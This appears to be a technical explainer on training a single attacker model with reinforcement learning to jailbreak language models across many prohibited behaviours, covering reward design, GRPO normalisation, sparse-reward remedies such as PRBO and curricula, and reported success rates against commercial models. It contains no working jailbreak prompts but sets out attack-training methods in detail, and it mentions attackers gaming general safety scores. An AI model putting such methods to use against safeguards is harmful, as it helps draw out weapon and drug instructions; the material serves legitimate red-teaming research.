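# Training one attacker model to elicit several prohibited behaviours

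## What it means to train one attacker for several behaviours

Before releasing a chatbot, companies use refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests or answer only the harmless part. The trained model usually refuses a blunt harmful request but often answers a carefully worded one. A jailbreak is a prompt that draws out an answer the model should have refused. Red teaming is the deliberate search for such failures by testers who intend to fix them. Automated red teaming uses one language model to find inputs that make another misbehave.

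Developers attack their own models before release because hostile users will do it afterwards. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for that one. Developers can repair failures they find before release. Perez and colleagues' tests on a DeepMind chatbot, for example, identified examples to delete from its training text and phrases to block. Human testers also find such failures, but they are expensive, and fixed lists of test questions become less useful over time. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety training can bring models top scores on standard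 benchmarks while people keep inventing new jailbreaks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's red team has successfully jailbroken every model it has tested.

### The roles in an attack

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tasks in which a model receives conflicting instructions from sources that it should trust to different degrees. In one harmless example, the operator of a chatbot gives it a PIN and tells it never to reveal the number, and a user then tries to get it. Revealing the PIN is the behaviour, meaning one specific thing that the model should refuse to do. The chatbot is the target, and the attacker is a second model that writes the user's message. A judge scores the chatbot's reply against a rubric, the written criteria for that one behaviour. Here the judge can be a short Python program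 that checks whether the digits appear in the reply. The rubric might need only one line, but somebody still has to decide whether revealing two of the four digits counts.

To train an attacker, researchers repeat this exchange many times. The attacker reads a description of the behaviour and writes a prompt, the target replies, the judge scores the result, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the attacker to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The target and the judge usually stay fixed. Guo and colleagues instead held the attacker fixed and trained the target to resist it. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI trained the attacker and the target together, on tasks that included keeping a PIN secret.

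Requests for dangerous knowledge need a more capable judge, because no short program can tell usable instructions from vague or mistaken ones. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, attacked two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with requests about drugs, explosives and chemical or biological agents, and had a language model score each reply from 0 to 100. A reply that merely failed to refuse earned no points. It had to be technically credible and specific to the substance, and only a score of 100 counted as a success. Each substance counted as a separate behaviour. Training on eight behaviours may therefore mean training on eight similar requests about different things, which matters when interpreting reports that skill carried over from some behaviours to others.

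Papers use different names for the attacker and the target. Burzyński and colleagues call the attacker an investigator, and Wallace and colleagues call the target a defender. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several turns of conversation, calls the target the victim.

### Three meanings of transfer

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different results, and a good number for one of them says little about the other two.

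Behaviour transfer is success on behaviours held out of the attacker's training that results from training on other behaviours. The attacker receives a description of a new behaviour and writes a new prompt for it. A capable model can write some working attacks with no special training, so Padmakumar and colleagues compared their trained attacker with the same 8-billion-parameter model before training, which they regard as a strong baseline. Only the trained attacker's gain over that baseline is evidence of transfer.

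A universal jailbreak is a fixed piece of text that works for many harmful requests. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a single suffix, a string of characters appended to the user's request. They optimised it on 25 harmful behaviours and tested it unchanged on 100 others. It worked on 98 per cent of the new behaviours against the open model Vicuna-7B and 84 per cent against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. No model in this design reads a new request and writes an attack to suit it, although the split into training and held-out behaviours resembles a test of behaviour transfer.

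Cross-target transfer is success against a model other than the one the attacker practised on. Zou and colleagues made suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones. Counting a behaviour as elicited if any of several suffixes worked, they elicited 86.6 per cent of 388 behaviours from GPT-3.5 and 2.1 per cent from Claude 2. Trained attackers also transfer unevenly. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker that had practised on a small Qwen model averaged about 91 per cent success in its own domain and about 42 per cent on unfamiliar targets, while one that had practised on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell only from 80 to 72 per cent. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models and replayed the attacks it found for each model against the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the other models, which Wallace and colleagues welcomed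 because it meant the attacker was looking for weaknesses specific to each model.

Work on suffixes often discusses universality and cross-target transfer together. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) call a suffix "universal" if it works on many prompts and "transferable" if it works on other models. A suffix can have either property without the other.

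This section concerns behaviour transfer, which in practice can overlap with universality. An attacker that puts every new request into the same template would pass a test on held-out behaviours, despite having learned little more than a fixed suffix contains. The success rate would look the same whether the attacker reused one template or adapted its prompts to each behaviour, so someone has to read the prompts to find out.

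### One attacker or many

In single-behaviour training, a tester trains a new attacker for each behaviour. The attacker reads a rubric r and writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and a judge assigns the score S_r(x, y). Training maximises the average of S_r(x, y) for that one r. Multi-behaviour training also averages over a set of rubrics, so one network must adapt its prompts to whichever r it is given.

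Training separate attackers is the obvious choice for a tester who cares about one worst case, since all the practice goes into it. The first argument for a joint attacker is cost. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, describe amortising the search. Finding out what kinds of prompt affect the target at all is the expensive part, and training one attacker on many goals means doing it only once. Burzyński and colleagues spent about $50 on a single-behaviour run and about $200 on a joint run covering eight behaviours, which is roughly half the price of eight separate attackers. The larger saving would come from reusing the joint attacker. They tried it on 39 further behaviours with no more training, where 39 more separate runs would have cost nearly $2,000. That saving is real only if experiments show that the attacker works on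 behaviours it has never practised.

Another reason is that a developer's list of prohibited behaviours is never finished. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that models that write code and operate software can fail in ways that ordinary content filters were not built to detect, such as producing malware, leaking private data or recommending software packages that do not exist. A company that learns of a new failure of this sort would like to test for it within days, perhaps before anyone has built a reliable detector. To match this situation, Padmakumar and colleagues trained their attacker without access to the detectors that would later decide whether it had succeeded. They relied instead on rubrics that another language model had written from a plain description of each goal. Wallace and colleagues want a similar attacker on a larger scale, one that OpenAI's staff can use on the next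 model or on a kind of product that did not exist during training.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that a model that refuses to explain how to hijack a car may still explain how to launder money. A general test for "advice on crime" can therefore find one weakness and miss another. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that an attacker rewarded by a general safety classifier might learn to elicit nothing but profanity. Its success rate would be high, but the developer would learn nothing from that rate about malware or fraud. Naming each behaviour in advance and reporting success on each at least makes the gaps in coverage visible.

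### From one general score to stated behaviours

The earliest trained attackers tended to find one weak spot and keep returning to it. Perez and colleagues used one language model to write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to judge whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before reinforcement learning, 3.7 per cent of the attacker's half a million questions drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning against the classifier's score raised the rate to more than 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the questions then contained the same word. The score did not reward the attacker for finding other weak spots. A stronger penalty for drifting from its original style of writing preserved more variety, but fewer questions succeeded.

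Zou and colleagues worked from a list of separate harmful requests, which was a step towards stated behaviours, but they didn't train an attacker. Their program swapped individual tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads) in the suffix and used the target's gradients to pick promising swaps, so it needed full access to the models it searched on. They added each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones, and found that this worked better than optimising for all of them from the start. The resulting strings tend to read as gibberish, which Li and colleagues consider a practical weakness because a developer can easily detect such text and defend against it.

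Since then, researchers have trained attackers that pursue a list of stated goals and write prompts in ordinary language. Beutel and colleagues had a language model generate a separate goal and criterion for each attack. The attacker's instructions included the goal, and a judge answered a yes-or-no question based on the criterion. They needed criteria like these for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the target will read. The hidden instructions can be for anything, so a general toxicity score could not identify a successful attack. A few months later, Li and colleagues used rubrics to describe behaviours and trained attackers that wrote readable prompts. They reached a 100 per cent success rate against a small Llama model on part of Zou and colleagues' benchmark. In September 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research group Transluce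 trained one attacker jointly on 48 behaviours involving dangerous materials and drugs. Burzyński and colleagues drew their own list of behaviours from these 48.

GPT-Red is the largest effort of this kind so far. Wallace and colleagues used about as much computing power to train it as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Its tasks cover prompt injection and jailbreaks of several sorts, and the attacker can try drafts on the target, read the replies and revise before it submits a final version. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, which differed from its training tasks, it found more working attacks than the human contestants had. Wallace and colleagues say they want one attacker with a wide range so that they don't need many specialised ones.

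### Counting successes

Most of these results are attack success rates, a term with two common meanings. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of behaviours the attacker elicits at least once within its allowed number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the name is misleading because it suggests a count of attacks, while published rates usually count goals, and papers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal.

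A more explicit measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the formula to a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each request and the other had one. An attack that succeeds on one try in 100 (p = 0.01) would score 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 per cent, if given 392 tries.

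For a trained attacker, an attempt usually means a new prompt and one reply to it. Burzyński and colleagues sampled 256 such pairs for each behaviour and mainly reported pass@1, the share of pairs that succeeded. A high pass@1 means the attacker is reliable. If pass@1 is low and pass@k is high, the attacker mostly fails, but the target still has a weakness that a patient user could find. A developer may care about that weakness just as much, since asking again takes almost no effort.

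## How training on several behaviours works

### The joint objective

With n behaviours on its list, the attacker learns to raise its expected score S_r(x, y), averaged over all n rubrics. In the notation of Burzyński and colleagues, it maximises

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_r E[S_r(x, y)], with x drawn from π_θ(· | r) and y drawn from p_M(· | x).

Here θ denotes the attacker's parameters, and training changes only these. π_θ(· | r) is the attacker's distribution over prompts given the description r, p_M(· | x) is the target's distribution over replies to the prompt x, and E is the average over both distributions.

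The method needs the rubric r both in the attacker's input and in the calculation of its score. Without r in its input, the attacker would have to write the same mixture of prompts for every behaviour, which is useless when each behaviour concerns a different substance. If the score didn't depend on r, training would not teach the attacker to use it.

J is a plain average, so it does not reward coverage. Scores of 100 on seven behaviours and 0 on the eighth average 87.5, the same as 87.5 on all eight. Li and colleagues use an objective that distinguishes these cases. They write each rubric as a question with a desired answer. One of their harmless examples asks whether the reply supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls, and the desired answer is yes. A verifier model reads the target's reply and assigns a probability to the desired answer, and the attacker's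 reward is the logarithm of that probability. Suppose one attacker gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on two behaviours, and another gets 0.3 on both. The plain average is higher for the first attacker (0.455 against 0.3), but the average logarithm is higher for the second (−1.20 against −2.36), because near-total failure on one behaviour greatly lowers the first attacker's average logarithm.

Li and colleagues tested their attackers on 3,600 rubrics based on common misconceptions and 3,804 based on descriptions in a manual of mental disorders. With 25 candidate prompts allowed for each rubric, the attackers succeeded on 85 per cent of the misconceptions and 81 per cent of the disorders. They had already reached 82 and 76 per cent before any training on rewards, after learning from examples to guess which prompt had produced a given reply. These results show that one attacker can follow thousands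 of different rubrics, but they are little evidence that it can elicit prohibited behaviours, because the target was a small Llama model with no particular reason to refuse questions on topics such as bullfighting.

Li and colleagues found that training directly on the rubric score worked much worse than a two-step method, in which one model wrote a reply that would satisfy the rubric and a second wrote a prompt to elicit that reply. Burzyński and colleagues use no intermediate reply and train directly on the judge's score, as in the formula above.

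### A separate rubric for each behaviour

The formula would still make sense if every S_r were the same general measure of harm. Beutel and colleagues showed in December 2024 what an attacker learns from such a measure. They divided red teaming into inventing goals and achieving them. Inventing goals was easy, because the goals only had to differ from one another and it didn't matter at this stage whether the target could be made to meet them. For prompt injection, they had GPT-4 Turbo write the goals, including harmless ones such as making the target urge its user to exercise every day. For unsafe content, they took conversations in which human testers had tried to provoke a chatbot, and had a model turn each one into a goal and a criterion. They told the model to write narrow criteria, such as explaining in detail how to embezzle money, and to avoid broad ones, such as explaining how to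 commit a crime. The score was the judge's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the reply met the criterion.

They compared this design with an attacker rewarded only by OpenAI's general moderation classifier, which rates how unsafe a piece of text is. Both kinds of attacker practised on GPT-4 Turbo and then received 654 goals not seen in training. The classifier-rewarded attacker succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts by the classifier's score, but its success rate was 0 by the criterion for the goal it had been given. It had learned to elicit some kind of unsafe text regardless of the goal.

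Adding the specific criterion helped less than one might expect. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged two scores, one from the goal's own criterion and one from the general classifier. The simplest version of their attacker then succeeded 89 per cent of the time by the classifier and 15 per cent by the criterion. The averaging explains much of the gap. A flagrantly unsafe reply on the wrong subject scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so an attacker can get half the maximum reward while ignoring its specific goal. Beutel and colleagues saw their attackers do roughly this, improving the classifier's score and largely ignoring the criterion. Multiplying the two scores would give such a reply zero, but far more attempts would then score zero too, which is a serious drawback when successes are already rare.

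The problem did not arise for prompt injection, where the specific criterion was the only measure of success. On goals held out of training, success rose from 2 per cent for an untrained attacker to 32 per cent for the simplest trained version. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, because making the target mention exercise is a different task from making it explain a crime, but they fit the explanation that the general half of the score was causing the attacker to stray from its goal.

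Later projects kept the specific rubric and made it more demanding. Burzyński and colleagues first require a reply to pass three basic checks, then assess it on six points of content. For refused requests, Wallace and colleagues use rubrics that measure how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer for the policy being tested. The attacker gets no reward if its prompt already contains the prohibited material and merely asks for a translation or another superficial change, because a user would learn nothing new from the reply. It also gets no reward if the prompt does not resemble a conversation that a real user might have. Without these checks, the attacker could satisfy a rubric but find no weakness in the target.

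Scores from separate rubrics are hard to compare because they are not on a common scale. A score of 60 for one behaviour might be a poor result that any prompt could achieve, while a score of 10 for another might be the best result in a week.

### Comparing attempts at the same behaviour

Reinforcement learning needs some notion of what counts as a good score. Older methods train an extra model to predict the score that an attempt should get. Burzyński and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dispenses with the extra model. For each behaviour the attacker writes a group of G prompts, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group:

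A_i = (S_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A_i is the advantage of attempt i. The update makes prompts like that one more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. In joint training, each update combines groups for several behaviours, but the algorithm computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each behaviour. Li and colleagues used a different algorithm, which learns from pairs of prompts with one marked as better, but they also paired only prompts written for the same goal.

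Suppose the attacker makes two attempts at an easy behaviour, scoring 70 and 90, and two at a hard one, scoring 0 and 10. If all four are compared with their overall mean of 42.5, both easy attempts are above it and both hard attempts are below it. The update would then make the attacker more likely to repeat its worse prompt for the easy behaviour and less likely to repeat its better prompt for the hard one. If scores are instead normalised separately for each behaviour, the better attempt at each has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, so the attacker learns which prompt was better for each behaviour.

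Subtracting the wrong mean adds noise to the update but does not change its average direction. The attacker can't choose which behaviour to elicit, and it can't make every prompt for the easy behaviour more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. The errors would cancel over an unlimited number of attempts, but not over a few dozen, where differences in reward between behaviours can easily outweigh those between prompts.

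Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the attacker is aiming at. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect for scores that are simply success or failure. If k of the G attempts succeed, the strength of the update is

√(k(G − k)) / G

multiplied by a term for how the successful attempts differ from the failed ones. The expression is the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all of them agree. In a group of 64, an even split gives 0.5 and a lone success gives about 0.12. Without the division, these strengths would be 0.25 and about 0.015. A lone success therefore carries about a quarter of the force of an even split when the algorithm divides, and only a sixteenth when it doesn't.

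With the division, training raises the average across behaviours of the arcsine of the square root of the success rate p, rather than the plain average success rate. This curve is steep near zero, so moving a behaviour from 1 to 2 per cent counts about four times as much as moving another from 50 to 51. A tester who wants to know whether each behaviour can be elicited at all may well prefer that weighting, although it helps only once a success has occurred.

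### When nearly every attempt fails

If all 64 attempts at a behaviour fail, every score and the mean are zero, so every advantage is zero and the algorithm can't favour the attempts that came closest. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the only remaining influence on such a group is the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Safety training makes the reward sparse in this sense by producing the same refusal over and over.

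The pass@k formula also gives the chance that a group contains at least one success, with k equal to the group size. For groups of 64, it gives these values:

| Success rate of one attempt | Groups with any success | Groups needed, on average, to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | about 1,560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | about 157 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | about 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | about 2 |
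| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 1 |

When an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 tries, fifteen out of sixteen groups are wasted and it makes little progress. An attacker that succeeds once in ten tries can use practically every group, so it can improve at almost every step. This matters more for training than its hundredfold higher success rate.

Burzyński and colleagues found behaviours at the hardest end of this range. For each of their two targets, they picked four behaviours on which an attacker with no reinforcement learning had no full successes in about 5,100 attempts. If the true success rate had been above roughly one in 1,700, the attacker would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Even at that rate, fewer than 4 per cent of groups would contain a full success. The targets were capable of giving the answers. When Burzyński and colleagues weakened the refusals, 16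 attempts at any of these behaviours had at least an 89 per cent chance of producing a full success.

Partial credit reduces the problem somewhat. In the table, each attempt either succeeds or fails, but a judge that scores from 0 to 100 can give a slightly less vague answer a higher score, and the algorithm can learn from the difference. This doesn't help when the target refuses outright, because every refusal gets the same score. Li and colleagues had a finer signal for some of their tasks because they could read the target's internal probabilities and reward a prompt for making the desired text more likely, even if the target never wrote it. Other remedies temporarily replace the target with a more compliant version of itself, or sample replies from such a version.

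Groups also stop being useful when an attacker nearly always succeeds. At a 99% success rate, about half of its groups of 64 contain only successes and have no effect on training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* describes a run in which training with GRPO on 30 prompts produced no learning, after which the researchers enlarged the set to 1,000. They suspect that the groups for many prompts had become uniform, leaving a few others to dominate the updates, but they did not count the uniform groups. Attackers in Burzyński and colleagues' joint runs learned from only eight behaviours, so a short list does not by itself prevent learning.

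Some versions of the algorithm discard uniform groups to reduce computation. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, a study of training on hard mathematics problems, point out that this discards the problems a model can't yet solve. A red team using such a version could plan to train its attacker on 48 behaviours but actually train it on only 30, and the average score wouldn't show the difference.

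Adding behaviours to the list does not by itself make any one of them easier to elicit. If eight behaviours each have a success rate of one in 1,000, a training step with a group of attempts at each, 512 in total, has a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Making all 512 attempts at one behaviour would give the same chance. A joint run has an advantage only if success on one behaviour raises the success rate on another.

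### Forty-eight behaviours in one run

The best-known joint run, which predates most of this analysis, is described in *Automatically Jailbreaking Frontier Language Models with Investigator Agents*, published in September 2025. Neil Chowdhury, Sarah Schwettmann and Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce trained attackers on their 48 requests about dangerous materials and drugs. They reported success rates of 78 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5-main, 92 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 90 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Burzyński and colleagues describe several variants of the training, including one that uses a proxy reward designed for rare behaviours, one that needs only the target's replies and one that combines the scores from several targets.

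The percentages are probably averages of success rates over the list of 48 requests, with each behaviour contributing its own probability of success. The figure of 78 per cent for GPT-5-main doesn't fit a simple count of the behaviours elicited, because 37 out of 48 would round to 77 per cent and 38 to 79. Burzyński and colleagues also say they follow this study in reporting pass@k, which is a probability of that kind.

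How alarming such an average is depends on k. If 90 per cent is the chance of success on a single try, the target's refusals have almost completely failed for these requests. If it is the chance of at least one success in 32 tries, an attacker who succeeded on 7 per cent of individual tries would reach it. Both weaknesses would be worth fixing, but the first is much more severe.

The attackers had trained on all 48 behaviours, so these figures are not evidence of transfer to untrained behaviours. They do show that one training effort can cover a long list of similar requests against strong commercial models, and that the attacker doesn't have to be as large or capable as its target.

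The companies have since replaced all three targets, and the replacements vary in how well they resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safeguard testing group FAR.AI, compared four newer models in July 2026 by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the group ran, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The group did jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest of the four models. Cost per universal jailbreak and average success over 48 requests measure different things, so the two studies can't show how much any one company improved. The 2025 percentages are best read as a result about the training method.

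### The natural-curriculum hypothesis

Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt also proposed a reason why the joint run worked. A list of related behaviours usually contains some that are easy to elicit from the target and some that are hard. The attacker succeeds on the easy ones first and learns something general about how to phrase a request. It then begins to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and those successes provide further training signal. This happens without anyone arranging the behaviours in order, and Burzyński and colleagues call it a natural curriculum.

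Very little skill has to carry over from easy behaviours to hard ones, which makes the idea more plausible. Suppose practice on easy behaviours raises the success rate on a hard one from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The share of useful groups, those with at least one success, then rises from 6 to 47 per cent, and ordinary training can raise the success rate further. A tester might still conclude that nothing had transferred, because the attacker fails 99 times out of 100. The same tenfold improvement starting from one in 100,000 achieves almost nothing, since it leaves more than 99 per cent of groups without a success. A natural curriculum should therefore depend on having behaviours of intermediate difficulty.

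Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion much more rigorously in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a simplified language model that learns to carry out chains of operations and is rewarded only when its final answer is right. Training only on long chains gives the model almost no signal at the start. When trained on a mixture of lengths, it learns the short chains first, and these keep providing a signal while it becomes able to solve slightly longer ones. Progress is steady if each length is only moderately greater than the last, but with large gaps, performance stays flat for a long time and then jumps, or never improves. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

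Prohibited behaviours may not be related as simply as short and long multiplication problems are, and experiments on other tasks suggest that the relation between tasks matters a good deal. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a path-finding puzzle that it could not initially solve. The model had to find the route to a given endpoint on a map with ten branches leading out from the centre, each ten steps long. Plain reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods intended to cope with scarce rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh then made half the training set an easier puzzle, with five branches of five steps, and the model learned to solve both without any change to the algorithm.

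Two other easy puzzles did not help the model learn the hard one. When the easy map had only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit, which does not work on a map with ten. When the branches were only two steps long, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to go back after a wrong turn. In both cases it mastered the easy half of its training set, but its success rate on the hard half stayed at zero. An attacker could fail in the same way if it learns a trick that elicits the easy behaviours on its list but does not work on the hard ones.

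Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems to training can hinder a model's learning on hard ones. They trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems that it almost never solved, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones that it already solved about 30 per cent of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but then levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone. When the added problems were ones it solved about 60 per cent of the time, it learned to solve even fewer hard ones. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one. A closely related easy problem slowed it less, but training on the hard problem alone was still faster.

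Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference. Reinforcement learning tends to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards, and the same parameters are used for every problem. Under the formula for update strength, a behaviour that succeeds half the time contributes about 0.5 at every step. One that succeeds once in 1,000 tries contributes about 0.12, but only in 6 per cent of its groups, so its average is less than 0.01. Other things being equal, the easy behaviour has more than sixty times as much influence on the attacker. If the two behaviours call for similar prompts, training on the easy one also helps with the hard one. Otherwise it may make the attacker less likely to use the few prompts that could have elicited the hard one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which studied hard programming problems, likewise found that a large mixed collection does not always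 contain a useful progression and that adding loosely related problems may not help.

None of these experiments involved attackers, and jailbreaks may suit a natural curriculum better than mathematics does. The 48 requests differ mostly in the substance they name, so a way of asking that works for one could well work for another, though less often. In this way they resemble the five-branch and ten-branch puzzles more than two unrelated algebra problems. There would be less reason to expect the same benefit from a list that mixed drug synthesis with malware and financial fraud.

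The hypothesis would be weaker if hard behaviours began to succeed before the easier ones, or at the same time, because the easier ones could then hardly have prepared the attacker for them. A better test would train the attacker on the hard behaviours alone, with the same total number of attempts as the joint run. If the attacker did equally well, the easy behaviours had contributed only extra practice. A comparison that gave the joint run more attempts would not reveal this.

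Another useful test would be to replace the easy behaviours with unrelated ones that are equally easy. If these helped just as much, the attacker must have gained something other than skill at a particular kind of request. One obvious possibility is that it learned to stop refusing. The attacker is itself a safety-trained model, and Burzyński and colleagues report that theirs often refused at first to write attack prompts. Almost any rewarded behaviour might teach it to comply, and it could then elicit hard behaviours even if the target's weaknesses had nothing in common.

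The evidence from attackers is suggestive so far. Burzyński and colleagues trained attackers jointly on several behaviours, with no remedy for sparse reward. This worked well against gpt-oss-120b, which produced many of the behaviours before the attacker had any reinforcement learning, but two of the three equivalent runs against Google's gemma-4-31b-it made almost no progress. A natural curriculum would produce this pattern, since only gpt-oss-120b had behaviours that were easy to elicit at the start. But the two models differ in many other ways, and gpt-oss-120b may simply be easier to attack.

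## One behaviour against eight: a direct comparison

Burzyński and colleagues ran both single-behaviour and eight-behaviour training with the same attacker model, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, against the same two targets. A method called PRBO almost never produced a full success when they trained a separate attacker for each behaviour. It did best when they trained one attacker on eight behaviours together, both on those eight and on 39 others not used in training. Their follow-up tests explain only part of this reversal, and the results are harder to compare because the two experiments used different behaviours.

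### Three training methods

In direct training, the attacker trains against the original target throughout, and its only reward is the judge's score. PRBO, short for "propensity bound", is a proxy reward. It scores a reply from a copy of the target modified to refuse rarely, then subtracts a penalty if the original target would be less likely than the copy to write that reply. Curriculum of Models trains the attacker first against the modified copy, then against versions that refuse more and more, and finally against the original target.

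Transluce devised PRBO for behaviours that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. Its summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a careers site run by a mathematics video channel, describes the measure as a lower bound on how often and how much a model's replies satisfy a criterion stated in words. For a prompt x and a reply y drawn from the modified copy, the reward is

R(x, y) = λS(x, y) + log p_M(y | x) − log q(y | x).

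Here p_M is the original target's distribution over replies, q is the modified copy's, and λ sets the weight of the judge's score S, which is shifted so that a perfect reply scores 0 and a worthless one −100. If the copy gives a certain perfect reply one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 10,000, the reward is log(0.0001/0.1), or about −6.9. A prompt that raises the original's rate to one in 1,000 gets a reward of about −4.6. The attacker can learn from that difference, even though a group of 64 replies from the original would probably contain no success with either prompt.

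The "bound" in the name comes from a standard inequality: the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Averaged over the copy's replies, R therefore can't exceed

log E[e^(λS)], with y drawn from the original target.

The term e^(λS) is 1 for a perfect reply and close to 0 for a poor one, so this quantity roughly tracks the logarithm of the original target's chance of giving a perfect reply. Increasing the attacker's average reward raises a lower bound on that quantity. Burzyński and colleagues used a later version that also samples a reply from the original target and keeps the higher of the two rewards, minus a small correction, so real successes can contribute to training once they appear.

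Under the curriculum, the attacker moves to the next version of the target when the average score of its latest group reaches a threshold. In joint training each behaviour advances separately, so in the same step the attacker may be trying to elicit one behaviour from the original target and another from a compliant version. The versions have to be close together. In a test on one behaviour with much larger gaps between versions, all three attackers reached the original target but then failed against it.

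PRBO and the curriculum need access to the target's parameters to make the modified versions. Direct training needs only the target's replies, so it is the only one of the three that an outsider could run on a commercial model.

### Eight behaviours together

Burzyński and colleagues started from Transluce's list of 48 requests and dropped one because even the compliant copy of Gemma gave no high-scoring answers to it. They split the remaining 47 at random, with 8 for training and 39 held out. They trained 18 attackers, three for each combination of three methods and two targets. Each attacker then made 256 attempts at each of the 47 behaviours against the unmodified target, or about 12,000 attempts per attacker.

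The table gives average pass@1 on the held-out behaviours, alongside results for separate attackers that each trained and tested on a single hard behaviour. The results for separate attackers are averaged over four behaviours, which differ between the targets.

| Method | Gemma, separate attackers | Gemma, joint attacker | gpt-oss-120b, separate attackers | gpt-oss-120b, joint attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
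| Direct training | 0% | 7.0% | 4% | 56.4% |
| PRBO | 2% | 60.0% | under 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of Models | 16% | 44.2% | 45% | 54.3% |

The 7 per cent average for joint direct training on Gemma comes almost entirely from one of the three runs, which must have averaged about 21 per cent, because the other two had essentially no success. All three runs of both PRBO and the curriculum achieved substantial success. Against gpt-oss-120b, every run of every method worked, and the three methods' averages are within nine percentage points of one another.

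The Gemma results are better evidence of behaviour transfer than the gpt-oss-120b results. The attackers for direct training had all received some preparation so that they would not refuse to write prompts, yet two of them elicited almost nothing from Gemma. Evidently, being willing to write prompts is not enough to elicit behaviours from Gemma, and the PRBO and curriculum attackers had learned something from eight behaviours that helped with the other 39. It's harder to say how much the attackers learned from training against gpt-oss-120b, because a similarly prepared attacker with no reinforcement learning could already elicit many of the 47 behaviours from it. Some of the success on held-out behaviours may therefore not come from training on the eight.

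### One behaviour at a time

For single-behaviour training, Burzyński and colleagues used only the four behaviours per target that their attacker had never fully elicited before reinforcement learning. They tested Gemma with and without written reasoning before its answer. This gave twelve combinations of behaviour and target, and they ran each method three times on each combination.

The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve settings. Direct training had full successes in only one setting, and PRBO exceeded 1 per cent in only one. However, the curriculum's lead was sometimes very small. In two of the Gemma settings, it had two or three successes in 768 attempts, while the other methods had none. Against gpt-oss-120b, every curriculum run succeeded at least once, and the averages for the four behaviours ranged from 26 to 61 per cent.

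These figures count only perfect scores. Burzyński and colleagues also report how often replies earned at least three of the rubric's six points for content. Averaged over the four behaviours, the curriculum reached that threshold in 93 per cent of attempts against Gemma without reasoning, and a perfect score in 16 per cent. Gemma had almost stopped refusing these attackers, but its answers usually lacked some of the detail the rubric required.

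PRBO also does better by the lower standard. Against gpt-oss-120b, its separate attackers earned at least three points in about 47 per cent of attempts, though they almost never earned all six. Direct training on Gemma scored zero even when a single point was enough, so those attackers seem to have learned nothing useful. A developer worried about partial help with a weapon would therefore rank the two methods differently from one who looked only at perfect scores, which are close to zero for both.

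### Why PRBO did better in joint training

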